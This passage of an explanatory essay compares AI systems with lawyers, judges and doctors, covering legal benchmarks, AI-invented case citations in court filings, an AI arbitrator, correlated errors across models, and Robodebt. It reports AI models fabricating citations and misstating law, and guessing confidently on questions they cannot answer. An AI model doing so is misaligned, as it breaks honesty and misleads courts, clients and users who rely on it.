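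The lawyers did better than the AI products on four of the ten types of question, mainly where the answer depended on context, on complicated laws in several jurisdictions, or on judgment in combining sources. One question asked what remedies California gives if a "sponsor" sells through an unlicensed broker. The lawyers recognized this as a question about selling securities and scored 100%. The AI products scored between 3% and 80%, and some answered as if it were about real estate. The AI products did better on whether the Federal Trade Commission can regulate nonprofit organizations, scoring at least 80%. The lawyers scored 18% because they barely explained the exceptions to the general rule.

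The lawyers often lost points in this way for short answers, but they had fewer zeros than the AI products. An answer earned two of the three points for accuracy if its conclusion was right and its errors or omissions were minor, and none if it was wrong or missing. Imagine one adviser whose 100 answers all earn two points, and another who gives 80 perfect answers and 20 wrong ones. The first scores 67% for accuracy and the second 80%, but a client who can't tell which answers are wrong may be safer with the first. (A few of the AI products' zeros were harmless, because the software returned nothing and any user would have noticed.)

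Vals AI also reports that the AI products outscored the lawyers on 75% of the questions, by an average of 31 points, and that the lawyers led by an average of 9 points where they won. Those figures imply an overall AI lead of at least 21 points, but the actual lead was 5 to 9. The margins must come from a different calculation, perhaps one that uses the best AI answer to each question, so they aren't a reliable estimate of what a firm would gain from buying one product.

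The human baseline was the average lawyer working without AI. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) points out that these lawyers apparently had no strong incentive to spend long on each question and no supervising partner to send back weak answers. For many clients, the alternative to an AI system is now a lawyer who uses AI. *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that most legal professionals use general-purpose AI tools at work, but Vals AI didn't test lawyers who had them.

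Several of the best-known companies are also missing from the legal research study. Vals AI's first report, in February 2025, covered products from Harvey, Thomson Reuters, vLex and Vecflow on tasks such as summarizing documents. LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) lists none of them there. Vals AI lets companies withdraw before publication, and Artificial Lawyer reports that at least one major vendor took the test and then withheld its results. Companies have more reason to withdraw after a bad score than a good one, so the published scores may be better than those of legal research tools in general.

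Specialized tools did worse in earlier tests. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* cites a 2025 Stanford study by Varun Magesh and colleagues that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33%. The researchers counted an answer as a hallucination if it stated the law wrongly or cited a source that didn't support it. They tested the tools in 2024 and did not give lawyers the same questions, so the figures are now mostly of historical interest.

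By 2026, researchers were testing questions that call for more judgment. In *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (Salinas and colleagues, 2026), 16 American law professors wrote and answered 40 questions of the kind that students ask in contracts courses, then compared human and AI answers without knowing which was which. They preferred the AI answer about 75% of the time, and flagged 3.5% of AI answers as harmful, compared with 12.1% of professors' answers. The AI outperformed the typical professor, but the best professor did about as well as the models. Explaining contract law to a student is also much simpler than advising a client when the facts are incomplete.

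Whole assignments look much harder for AI. Harvey, which sells AI to law firms, published a test of more than 1,200 tasks modeled on law-firm work. *Harvey Unveils Initial Results of Legal AI Benchmark LAB* (Baruo, 2026) reports that leading models completed fewer than 10% of them in May 2026. But a task counted as complete only if the work met every criterion, with about 60 criteria per task. A system that met each criterion 96% of the time, with its failures scattered at random, would complete about 9% of the tasks. Lawyers might also fail most of them under this rule, so the result doesn't show that a firm should prefer its own staff. Stronger models have also come out since.

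### Fabricated citations

The research tests left out preparing documents for court, where AI's failures have been most embarrassing. A language model writes by predicting what text is likely to come next, and American case citations follow a strict pattern. *State v. Smith*, 322 Neb. 892, for example, begins on page 892 of volume 322 of the Nebraska Reports. A model that has learned the pattern can complete it without looking anything up, so it can produce a flawless-looking citation to a case that doesn't exist. Legal research tools reduce the risk by searching a database first and giving the model the documents they find, but the model can still misread or misquote them.

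The problem became widely known in 2023 with *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers over a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, has since built a database of court decisions that deal with AI-invented material. It contained 2,334 cases on November 23, 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). A separate British list kept by the barrister Matthew Lee reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October (Lee, 2026).

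The number of cases grew quickly and now seems to be falling. Langham (2026), using Charlotin's data, counts 11 American cases in 2023, 37 in 2024 and 524 in 2025. Robert reports 462 cases worldwide in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth up to late November. Charlotin attributes the decline mainly to better AI models and tools.

Some of this decline will probably disappear as more cases are added. The database listed 2,184 cases on October 12, according to the legal software company Vaquill (2026). It had therefore gained 150 by November 23, when it contained only 117 from the fourth quarter. At least 33 of the added cases must be from before October, so the latest quarters' totals are still rising.

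The errors are also getting harder to spot. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) quotes a federal appeals court, which said in February that the problem "now often manifests as false quotes or statements of law". Advocate Magazine's *How AI introduces errors into your documents* describes real cases cited for points they don't support. These citations pass any check that only confirms the case exists. If such errors are replacing invented cases, the count could fall faster than the number of misleading briefs.

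Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, covers decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material, plus some in which nobody confirmed the use of AI. It leaves out errors that no court discussed. Even a complete count would not give an error rate, because the database does not include the number of filings that people prepared with AI.

Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* tries to estimate the error rate by comparing about 955 American cases in the database with roughly 40 million lawsuits filed since the start of 2023, which gives about one in 41,000. Clio, which sells software to law firms, concedes that this misses errors nobody caught. The larger problem is that most of those lawsuits may not contain an AI-written brief. If 10% did, the rate among them would be about one in 4,200, and if only 1% did, about one in 420.

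Nobody keeps a comparable record of human errors, although lawyers were misquoting cases long before ChatGPT. *State v. Smith* shows how hard it would be to compile such a record. In December 2026, Nebraska's Supreme Court found two fictitious citations in a brief in that case. The lawyer could not explain them but said she had not used generative AI to write that part, and the court did not determine where they came from. Newsroom America's *The Cat Anomaly #22* (2026) reports that a tracker of AI failures, separate from Charlotin's, included the case anyway. If trackers assume that AI invented every nonexistent case, the human error rate will appear to be zero.

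Hicks notes that most of the decisions in Charlotin's database involve people representing themselves. Without AI, many of them would have filed a worse document or none, so their mistakes can't be counted against AI as if a lawyer would otherwise have written the brief. Charlotin told Robert that there aren't "that many cases, all things considered". He may be right about filings that cite invented cases, but his data can't show how often AI leads people to misstate real ones.

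### A car accident and two states' laws

Judging is the hardest legal work to score. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5 a hypothetical case that Daniel Klerman and Holger Spamann had earlier given to 61 US federal judges. A woman is badly injured in a car that her friend is driving, and a court values her pain and other non-economic losses at $750,000. The judge has to decide whether the law of Kansas or Nebraska applies. Kansas limits such damages to $250,000 and Nebraska has no limit.

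The answer depends on where she sues. Wyoming has a simple rule and applies the law of the state where the accident happened. South Dakota has a looser standard and applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. Klerman and Spamann took this to mean the state where both people lived at the time.

The researchers varied where the lawsuit was filed, where the accident happened, and which party was more sympathetic. A party might be a paramedic in one version and a drug dealer in another. The accident always happened in one of the two states while both parties lived in the other, so the Wyoming rule and the South Dakota standard led to opposite results. GPT-5 decided each of the eight resulting versions 25 times.

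GPT-5 chose the legally correct state in all 200 runs, while the judges did so 52% of the time. Neither favored the more sympathetic party, but the judges' results differed greatly between versions.

| Place of lawsuit | Facts | Correct law | Judges correct | GPT-5 correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wyoming | Accident in Nebraska | Nebraska | 7 of 8 | 50 of 50 |
| Wyoming | Accident in Kansas | Kansas | 3 of 5 | 50 of 50 |
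| South Dakota | Both lived in Nebraska | Nebraska | 16 of 25 | 50 of 50 |
| South Dakota | Both lived in Kansas | Kansas | 6 of 23 | 50 of 50 |

Ten of 13 judges (77%) were correct under Wyoming's rule, compared with 22 of 48 (46%) under South Dakota's standard. Nearly four-fifths of the judges received the South Dakota version, so the overall figure of 52% depends mostly on how one reads that standard.

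Posner and Saran doubt that the case has only one right answer. The legal materials in the experiment list several factors, including where the injury happened, and they allow exceptions to applying the law of the shared home state. A judge who weighed these and applied the law of the place of the accident may have used the discretion that the standard gives.

But many judges misread the law. Of the 26 who departed from the expected answer in South Dakota, 14 wrote that the two people lived in different states. That was true only after one of them moved, following the accident, and the standard depends on where they lived when the accident happened. If we treat the other 12 departures as acceptable, the judges' score rises from 52% to 72%, which is still well below GPT-5's.

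The judges had only 50 minutes and no clerks or colleagues to consult, so they would probably do better in a real case. GPT-5's task was also easy in some respects, because an earlier judge had already established the facts and the file contained both sides' arguments and every source they cited. The 200 runs are more like asking one judge the same questions repeatedly than consulting 200 judges, which matters if many courts use the same system.

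Accuracy varied widely between models. Google's Gemini 3 Pro was also correct every time, but GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, was correct only 50% of the time because it applied the law of the shared home state even in Wyoming.

### Error or good judgment?

The judges seem to have disliked the Kansas limit on damages. They applied it in 31% of their cases, whereas following the expected answer would have meant applying it in 46%. Posner and Saran suggest that some judges wanted a disfigured woman to receive full compensation, but acknowledge that the sample is too small to be sure.

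Legal scholars have argued for about a century over whether judges should let justice and policy influence their decisions. Formalists think a judge should apply the rule whatever the result. Legal realists say that these considerations have always influenced judges, and some think the law is better for it, because a rule written in advance will sometimes produce a result that nobody wanted. A realist could therefore regard GPT-5's perfect score as a defect.

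In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o an appeal in a war-crimes case that 31 federal judges had also considered. The model followed precedent regardless of how sympathetic the defendant was, as law students had done in the same experiment, while sympathy for the defendant influenced the judges. Posner asked in a lecture, "Would you want law students to be judges?" (University of Chicago Law School, *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*).

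Klerman and Spamann ran their experiment in 2017 and 2018. In 2019 the Kansas Supreme Court struck down the state's limit on damages as unconstitutional, which gives the realists some support, because the judges who avoided the limit may have sensed a real injustice. But the Kansas court removed the limit openly, for everybody, and gave its reasons. In the South Dakota version of the experiment, 17 judges avoided the limit by choosing Nebraska law when the expected answer was Kansas law, and none of them mentioned the limit in their explanations. If the limit did influence them, the driver who had to pay an extra $500,000 could not have challenged the real reason on appeal.

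That makes the departures hard to defend as good judgment, even for someone who thinks the limit was unfair. A judge who openly argued for an exception would have a much better case. Two judges in Wyoming did this, relying on an exception for laws that offend public policy, but the experiment scored their decisions as wrong along with the other departures.

Scoring accuracy requires knowing the right answer. Nearly all lawyers would agree on that answer under the Wyoming rule, but under the South Dakota standard, the score measures agreement with the two researchers who designed the test.

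Measuring how often an AI system agrees with judges doesn't show whether its decisions are correct. If 60% of judges would decide a case one way and 40% the other, a program that always gives the majority's decision will agree with a randomly chosen judge 60% of the time. Two randomly chosen judges will agree with each other only 52% of the time. The program would therefore score higher than a judge, even if the minority were right.

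Predictions of court decisions can be checked against what the court decides. *Predicting the Court* (Stillwell and Harrington, 2026) tested four leading models on every case argued in the US Supreme Court's 2025 term. It found that some predictions were surprisingly accurate, but that the usual measures overstated how well the models did. A perfect forecaster would help a lawyer advise a client on whether to settle, but its accuracy wouldn't show that it should be the judge, because it would predict a court's bad decisions as reliably as its good ones.

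A better test would have several lawyers answer each question separately before anyone scores the AI system. Where nearly all of them agree, a different answer can count as an error. Where they split, a panel could ask only whether a reasonable judge could reach the decision and whether its stated reasons support it. Many AI systems and judges might pass, and the choice between them would then depend on cost, speed or who ought to decide. Posner prefers that a human make such close calls: "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it."

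### The AI arbitrator

AI is easier to try in arbitration, where the parties pay a private decision-maker to settle their dispute, than in court, because both sides can agree to use it. The American Arbitration Association, the largest provider in the United States, launched what it calls an AI arbitrator in November 2025. According to its launch announcement, *AAA-ICDR AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025), the association trained the system on its own past construction awards and on expert-labeled examples. The association started with two-party construction disputes that need no live testimony, and plans to add other industries and larger claims.

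The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* describes a system in which a person decides every case. The parties submit their arguments and evidence, the AI summarizes them, and the parties correct the summaries. The AI then analyzes the main issues and drafts an award, which a human arbitrator reviews, revises if necessary and issues. If either party objects to using the system, the case goes through ordinary arbitration.

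The association reports cost savings of 35% to 45% and decisions 20% to 25% sooner, but it doesn't give the number of cases behind these figures. Humans issue all the awards, so the AI has not decided any disputes on its own. Selection may also explain some of the savings, because two companies that both agree to try the system may have a simpler or friendlier dispute than most.

The parties can correct the AI's summaries, but they never see its analysis of the issues or its draft award. Only the arbitrator can catch a mistake in the draft, and an arbitrator who starts from a well-written draft may be inclined to accept it. The association could measure this by having a second arbitrator decide some of the same disputes without the draft. It could also publish how often arbitrators change the AI's proposed outcome. A figure near zero might mean that the drafts are excellent or the reviews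 superficial, and the second arbitrator's decisions would help show which.

### What happens to clients

None of these comparisons measures what happened to clients. Vals AI graded answers, Charlotin counts court decisions about hallucinated material, and Posner and Saran used an invented case. A better answer to a research question may not change the result of a lawsuit. Charlotin told AFP, in *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), that some lawyers who cite invented cases still win "because they were right on the merits".

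A trial would be fairly easy to run for debt lawsuits, which people often lose by not responding. Researchers could randomly offer people being sued either an AI system that helps them respond or a comparison option, such as a lawyer or the court's ordinary forms, and compare the results in court records. If AI reduced the share of people who lose by default from 70% to 60%, the trial would need only about 350 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The medical trials described earlier need thousands because serious harm is much rarer than losing by default.

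The researchers should also record how much each person ended up paying, since someone can respond to a lawsuit and still lose it. They should follow people long enough to find bad settlements and missed deadlines, and count those who gave up on the AI system.

Winning is a less reliable measure of success in law than recovery is in medicine. A patient's recovery harms nobody else, but when a debtor wins, a lender loses, and that lender may have been owed the money. If an AI system helped every debtor avoid paying, its users would be pleased, but many of the judgments would be wrong. The trial would therefore need independent lawyers to review a sample of cases, without knowing who had used AI, and judge whether the right side had won.

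## Whether machine errors fall differently from human errors

If a trial finds that an AI system and the doctors it might replace both get 5% of cases wrong, they can still differ in more than price and speed. The harm from 500 errors in 10,000 cases can vary greatly, depending on how serious the errors are, whether they occur together, whom they affect, whether anyone notices them in time, and whether someone can cause them on purpose.

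### Severity

Suppose doctors and an AI system each make 500 errors in 10,000 cases, and a minor error costs $500 while a serious one costs $100,000. If five of the doctors' errors are serious, their errors cost about $75 per case. If 20 of the AI system's errors are serious, its errors cost $224 per case, although the error rate is the same.

A typical trial would probably miss this difference. In 1,000 cases, we would expect two serious errors from the AI system and one or none from the doctors, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, suggest testing enough cases to expect at least about ten serious events. For harm that occurs in 0.2% of cases, this means 5,000 cases. Research on legal AI is further behind. According to Williams, existing studies count its failures without grading how bad they are.

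### Errors that arrive together

An AI system's errors may be correlated, meaning that they tend to occur together, because the same model makes every decision. A fault that affects one case can therefore affect all similar ones.

Let *n* be the number of cases, *p* the error rate and *r* the correlation between errors in any two cases. The variance of the total number of errors, a measure of how much that total fluctuates, is

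$$n\,p\,(1-p)\,[1+(n-1)\,r]$$

Each case contributes *p*(1 − *p*) to the variance by itself, plus *r* times that amount for each of the other *n* − 1 cases. These additions give the second term in the brackets, which disappears if errors are independent, because *r* is then zero.

With 10,000 cases and an error rate of 5%, the expected number of errors is 500 whatever the correlation between them. The standard deviation, which is roughly how far the total usually differs from 500, is about 22 if errors are independent and about 219 if the correlation *r* is 0.01.

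A correlation of 0.01 means that when the system gets one case wrong, the chance that it also gets another particular case wrong rises from 5% to just under 6%. This small increase has a large effect because 10,000 cases make almost 50 million pairs.

| Cases | Expected errors | Standard deviation, independent | Standard deviation, *r* = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 2.2 | 3.1 |
| 10,000 | 500 | 22 | 219 |
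| 1,000,000 | 50,000 | 218 | 21,800 |

Insurers rely on covering many cases to make their total losses predictable. If errors are independent, the standard deviation falls from 44% of the expected total at 100 cases to 0.4% at a million. If the correlation *r* between errors is 0.01, the standard deviation at a million cases is about 44%, the same as for 100 independent cases. An insurer covering the AI system would therefore need much larger reserves, and would probably charge for them, even if the system made no more errors than the doctors.

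Courts and hospitals can correct only a limited number of mistakes at a time. Suppose a court decides 10,000 cases a year, gets 5% wrong on average and can rehear 550. If errors are independent, wrong decisions will exceed 550 in about one year in 100. If errors are correlated with *r* = 0.01, this will happen in more than one year in three. Likewise, a hospital that can easily recall 20 patients a month for a second scan may not cope with 300 at once.

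Correlation between errors does not change their average number, so it would not matter to an organization that could handle any number of errors at once at the same cost per error.

### Do different models make the same mistakes?

A health service could try to reduce this risk by buying AI systems from several companies, but that works only if the systems fail on different cases. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options, two models that both made a mistake chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time. If they had picked a wrong option at random, they would have matched a third of the time. On another set, where most questions had ten options, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

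Models from the same company were more likely to share mistakes. More accurate models were also more likely to do so, even when they came from different companies. Better models may therefore make fewer errors but share a larger proportion of them.

Some of this agreement could come from faults in the tests. If the answer key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer will seem to share a mistake, and this will happen more often with accurate models.

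Later research used questions that weren't multiple-choice. In Chen (2026), *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, all 67 models failed on 17 of 330 math problems, or 5.2%. The correlations between pairs of models predicted a rate of only about 2%. Seventeen problems are too few for a precise estimate, but Chen also proves that pairwise correlations can't determine how often every model fails. For example, if three models are each wrong half the time and no two models' errors are correlated, all three could be wrong together in a quarter of cases, or never.

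*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. This is weaker evidence of a shared flaw, because an unlikely event will surprise all good forecasters at once.

### What a second opinion is worth

Suppose two advisers each answer 5% of yes-or-no questions wrongly. When they agree, the chance that both are wrong is about 0.3% if their errors are independent and about 2.8% if their errors have a correlation of 0.5. With that correlation, a second opinion that agrees with the first removes less than half of the original risk, although a patient may feel just as reassured.

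Asking the same model again adds very little. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) estimates that ten copies of one model are worth about 1.4 independent forecasters.

Using different models helps somewhat more. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven companies whether one sentence followed from another. In general, *k* models with an average error correlation of *r* are worth *k*/[1 + (*k* − 1)*r*] independent opinions. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

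Kohli estimates that panels of people were about twice as independent as panels of models. But the correct answer in this test was whatever most of 100 people had chosen, so the models may sometimes have been marked wrong for sharing a reasonable reading that most people rejected.

Having models vote doesn't solve the problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but a user would have had no way to tell which one.

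A doctor may be a better source of a second opinion on a model's diagnosis than another model. In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) compared physicians with five models on 2,133 written cases. When a model failed to list the right diagnosis, an individual physician listed it 30% to 38% of the time. Two models also chose the same wrong diagnosis more often than a model and a physician did.

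Those models were from the time of GPT-4, and doctors may be right less often when newer models are wrong. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) reports that five AI systems all got the main diagnosis wrong in eight of 150 cases. In seven of those eight, every participating physician who tried the case also got it wrong. Of the 40 cases in *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, the model solved 13 that most physicians did not, and both the model and most physicians failed on four. The model solved every case that most physicians in either group solved. These samples are small, but they suggest that doctors and good models increasingly fail on the same difficult cases.

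A second opinion is also less independent if the adviser has seen the first. Amoei and colleagues describe a later analysis of the trial by Everett and colleagues, in which doctors and an AI system assessed the same patients. The AI's answer included all of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of sampled cases when it answered second, but in 3% when it answered first. A clinic that wants an independent check should therefore get the AI's answer before showing it the doctor's.

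### When everyone uses the same adviser

Algorithmic monoculture occurs when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves that it can make decisions worse overall even if the algorithm is more accurate than each person it replaces.

Suppose two firms, in random order, each hire one of three candidates, only one of whom is any good. Each firm's own recruiter ranks the good candidate first 60% of the time, second 25% and third 15%. An algorithm does slightly better, with 63%, 24% and 13%. If both firms use it, they have the same ranking and hire its top two candidates, so one of them hires the good candidate 87% of the time.

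If the firms use their own recruiters, the first hires the good candidate 60% of the time. When it fails, the second ranks the remaining two candidates independently and chooses correctly 72.5% of the time, so one of the firms hires the good candidate 89% of the time. Yet each firm does better by using the algorithm, whatever the other does, so both adopt it and end up slightly worse off.

Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) show in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* that, in a more general version of this model, firms acting in their own interest always achieve at least half of the best possible result. They call this reassuring, but a society could still lose up to half of that result.

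The argument applies less directly to medicine, because hospitals don't compete for correct diagnoses as firms compete for applicants. Monoculture in medicine or law does more damage when someone who has received a wrong answer seeks a second opinion. Kim and colleagues simulated a similar situation for job applicants. Twenty firms each chose a language model at random and interviewed the quarter of applicants it ranked highest. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the firms had chosen applicants at random. Some of those 20% were probably unsuitable, since every firm had the same job description, but an applicant whom the models wrongly rejected had few other firms to try.

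### Concentration on particular groups

Errors can also be concentrated in one group of people. Suppose 200 of 10,000 patients have an unusual form of a disease, and an AI system gets 60% of them wrong. Its overall error rate would still be only 5% if it got 3.9% of the others wrong. A test on 1,000 patients would include only about 20 of these patients, and nobody would notice the problem unless they counted the errors in that group separately.

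*What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (Gitau, 2026) gives the example of software that counts cancerous cells in bone marrow cancer. The software may recognize typical cells but fail on a variant that is common in aggressive disease. Its average score would still look good, even though it failed in the cases where the right answer mattered most for treatment.

A model's errors may also fall mainly on one social group. *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (Cheong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which language models recommended harsher sentences for speakers of African American English. Human judges can have the same prejudice, but whether a defendant faces it depends on which judge hears the case. If every court uses the same model, a defendant can't avoid the model's prejudice by having the case transferred.

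### Errors that are hard to notice

An error does less harm if someone catches it in time. Amoei and colleagues point out that a confident wrong answer from a language model reads much like a right one. Gitau describes a program that assigns a 52% probability to one cell type and 48% to another, but reports only the first. The pathologist can't distinguish this result from one with a probability of 99%. A junior doctor with the same doubt might ask a colleague, though doctors can also be overconfident.

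Current AI models differ greatly in how often they guess when they can't give the right answer. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures this with AA-Omniscience, a test of factual questions. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026), it reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, at maximum effort, guessed on 59% of the questions it couldn't answer correctly instead of declining to answer. Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) gives rates of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort, and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

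These rates exclude every question the model got right, so they are not overall error rates. A model that knew the answers to 80 of 100 questions and guessed wrongly on 59% of the rest would give about 12 wrong answers and decline eight times. A model that knew only 60 but guessed wrongly on 4% of the rest would give about two wrong answers and decline 38 times. The second model is safer if a professional can take the 38 questions, but the first may be more useful to someone with nobody else to ask.

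### Deliberate exploitation

A farmer who plants one variety of a crop can lose the whole harvest to a single disease. Kleinberg and Raghavan note that computer-security researchers often compare identical machines to such a crop, because an attack that works on one works on all of them.

Suppose an AI system wrongly approves 2% of benefit claims in a random test, and then somebody discovers wording that gets a false claim approved nine times in ten. The overall rate hardly changes if one claim in 1,000 uses the wording, but wrong approvals rise to about 11% if it spreads online and one claim in ten uses it. The original test gave no way to predict this, because nobody in the sample was trying to defeat the system.

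People can also be deceived or bribed, but a trick that fools one clerk may fail with the next. A fraudster who practices on clerks also risks getting caught, whereas one with private access to the same model can try thousands of versions unnoticed. A sensible precaution is to limit what a fraudster can gain from a successful trick, as Utah's prescription pilot does by excluding controlled substances.

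### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which used simple automation rather than modern AI, applied one faulty rule to a great many cases. The Daily Aus' *Govt makes $475 million settlement for Robodebt victims* explains that the system compared the income welfare recipients reported each fortnight with the annual income on their tax returns. If the comparison suggested an overpayment, the system issued a debt notice without human oversight.

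The comparison was faulty because the system averaged a person's annual income over the year, as if everyone earned the same amount every fortnight. Suppose a student earned nothing for six months while receiving benefits, then found a job and earned A$26,000 in the other six. Averaging gives A$1,000 for each of the year's 26 fortnights. The student truthfully reported no income while on benefits, but would appear to have hidden A$1,000 every fortnight.

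Mortgage Business reports that the scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people between July 2015 and November 2019. The New Daily (2023) reports that the government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, and a later government put the number of victims above 500,000. Some of these people may have owed money, but averaging couldn't establish that they did.

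The government was slow to correct the problem even after it became public. According to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the public was heavily criticising the scheme by the end of 2016, but the government kept averaging incomes until November 2019. It agreed to cancel the debts in 2020, and a dispute over compensation lasted until 2025. If the scheme had raised debts at a steady rate, about two-thirds of them would have come after the criticism began.

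Michigan had a similar failure with MiDAS, an automated system for detecting unemployment fraud. Michigan Public's *State settles lawsuit over false unemployment fraud claims* (2017) reports that MiDAS flagged more than 50,000 potential cases in under two years, and that an initial state review found 93% of them wrong. Bridge Michigan adds that the state later admitted it had failed to have a person double-check the results.

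MiDAS wasn't modern AI either, so neither case shows how often a language model would wrongly accuse people. A good language model might have asked the student when the job began. But anyone who saw the averaging rule could work out its flaw, while a fault in a language model may be much harder to find.

### Human errors cluster too

Doctors and judges also make correlated errors, because they learn from the same textbooks and can share the same prejudices. Suppose 100 doctors handle 100 cases each, with an error rate of 5% and a correlation of 0.01 between errors by the same doctor. If different doctors' errors are independent, the total number of errors has a standard deviation of 31. For one AI system with the same error rate and a correlation of 0.01 across all 10,000 cases, it is 219. But a correlation of just 0.001 between different doctors' errors raises the doctors' figure from 31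 to 75. A fair comparison therefore has to include the correlation between professionals' errors as well.

People are also inconsistent. *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) compared three language models with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, in six experiments with about 50,000 decisions. The models' decisions varied far less than people's. This is an important advantage, because the result of a case should not depend on which judge hears it.

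However, consistency also makes errors correlated. Suppose 100 people bring identical valid claims and human judges wrongly reject 20 of them. An AI system that treats them all alike will reject either none or all 100. If it has a 10% chance of getting the rule wrong, it will make ten errors on average, half as many as the judges, but one time in ten all 100 people wrongly lose. Katz and Zamir also found the models too rigid. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law, and they disregarded the law when told to do justice.

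Models aren't always consistent, either. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025) tested them on 500 questions from appeals that had split the judges two to one, and found their answers unstable. These questions were unusually hard, so models may be more consistent in ordinary cases.

The best reply to the worry about correlated errors is that an organization can correct an AI system everywhere at once. Retraining thousands of doctors takes years, but a company can update or withdraw a model in a day, as Waymo did when it paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. But an update can introduce new faults just as quickly, and Robodebt shows that being able to fix a system quickly doesn't help if the people in charge refuse to do it.

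### What to measure before replacing professionals

Before an organization replaces professionals, it should give the AI system and the professionals the same cases, have each answer without seeing the other's work, and grade every error by severity. Amoei and colleagues propose such an audit. In their example of 1,000 cases, only the clinician is wrong in 8%, only the AI in 6%, and both in 1.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in only about 0.7% of cases, so the AI is a weaker check on the clinician than its accuracy suggests.

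They suggest rejecting a system if the overlap is more than 1.2 times what would be expected if errors were independent, with a separate, stricter limit for serious harm. The first limit is too strict to be practical. By their own calculation, a pair with independent errors would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000. A hospital would do better to estimate how many errors the second reader would catch and decide whether that justifies the cost.

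Monthly error totals can reveal correlation over time. With 1,000 cases a month and an error rate of 5%, the standard deviation of the total should be about seven if errors are independent and about 23 if *r* is 0.01. The same comparison for the professionals would show whether their errors cluster less. But a year of steady totals can't rule out a rare fault, such as one that appears only when a new disease spreads or a law changes, so testers should deliberately expose the system to such changes.

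The organization should also report errors separately for each group of patients or clients, and include enough cases from small groups to detect a problem. It can plant known errors among the AI's answers and count how many the staff catch. It can also pay outsiders to try to get false claims or dangerous prescriptions approved. It should hold a drill in which a tester reports a fault, and measure how long the staff take to stop the system, find everyone affected and reopen their cases.

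## Who is responsible when the system is wrong

When a doctor makes a harmful mistake, it is fairly clear who compensates the patient and who takes the blame. Doctors owe each patient a duty of care, and a patient injured by a careless doctor can sue for malpractice. *Explainability matters* (Wei, Verona and colleagues, 2025) points out that American doctors can't remove this duty by contract, although many states cap the damages. Malpractice insurance compensates patients whose doctors couldn't afford to. A licensing board can also stop a dangerous doctor from practicing, which protects future patients and gives every doctor a personal reason to be careful.

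These protections have gaps. A careful doctor who misses a rare disease has not been negligent, so the patient usually gets nothing. A patient whose doctor was negligent must still show that the mistake caused the harm, which is difficult if they were already very ill. France, Italy and many American states make this easier by compensating patients for a lost chance of recovery. If a missed diagnosis cuts someone's chance of survival from 60% to 40%, a court might award a fifth of the full damages.

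An AI system can't owe anyone a duty, because the law doesn't treat it as a person. Insurance is easier to carry over, since a company can buy a policy that covers its software. A licence is the hardest to replace because a program has no career to lose, although regulators can still withdraw the program to protect later patients.

### The responsibility gap and the moral crumple zone

We usually blame a machine's operator for using it wrongly, or its manufacturer if it doesn't work as promised. In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that when a machine learns from experience, neither of them may control or predict its behavior well enough to deserve the blame. This can leave a responsibility gap, in which a machine harms somebody and no person is fairly to blame.

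It is harder to hold someone responsible for a single error than for the decision to use the system. A company that measures an error rate of 8% can't tell which patients will get a wrong answer, but it knows that about 80 in every 1,000 will. We can blame the company if it hid that figure or sold a system it knew was too dangerous. If it tested the system honestly and patients had no better alternative, perhaps nobody did anything wrong, just as nobody did when the careful doctor missed a rare disease.

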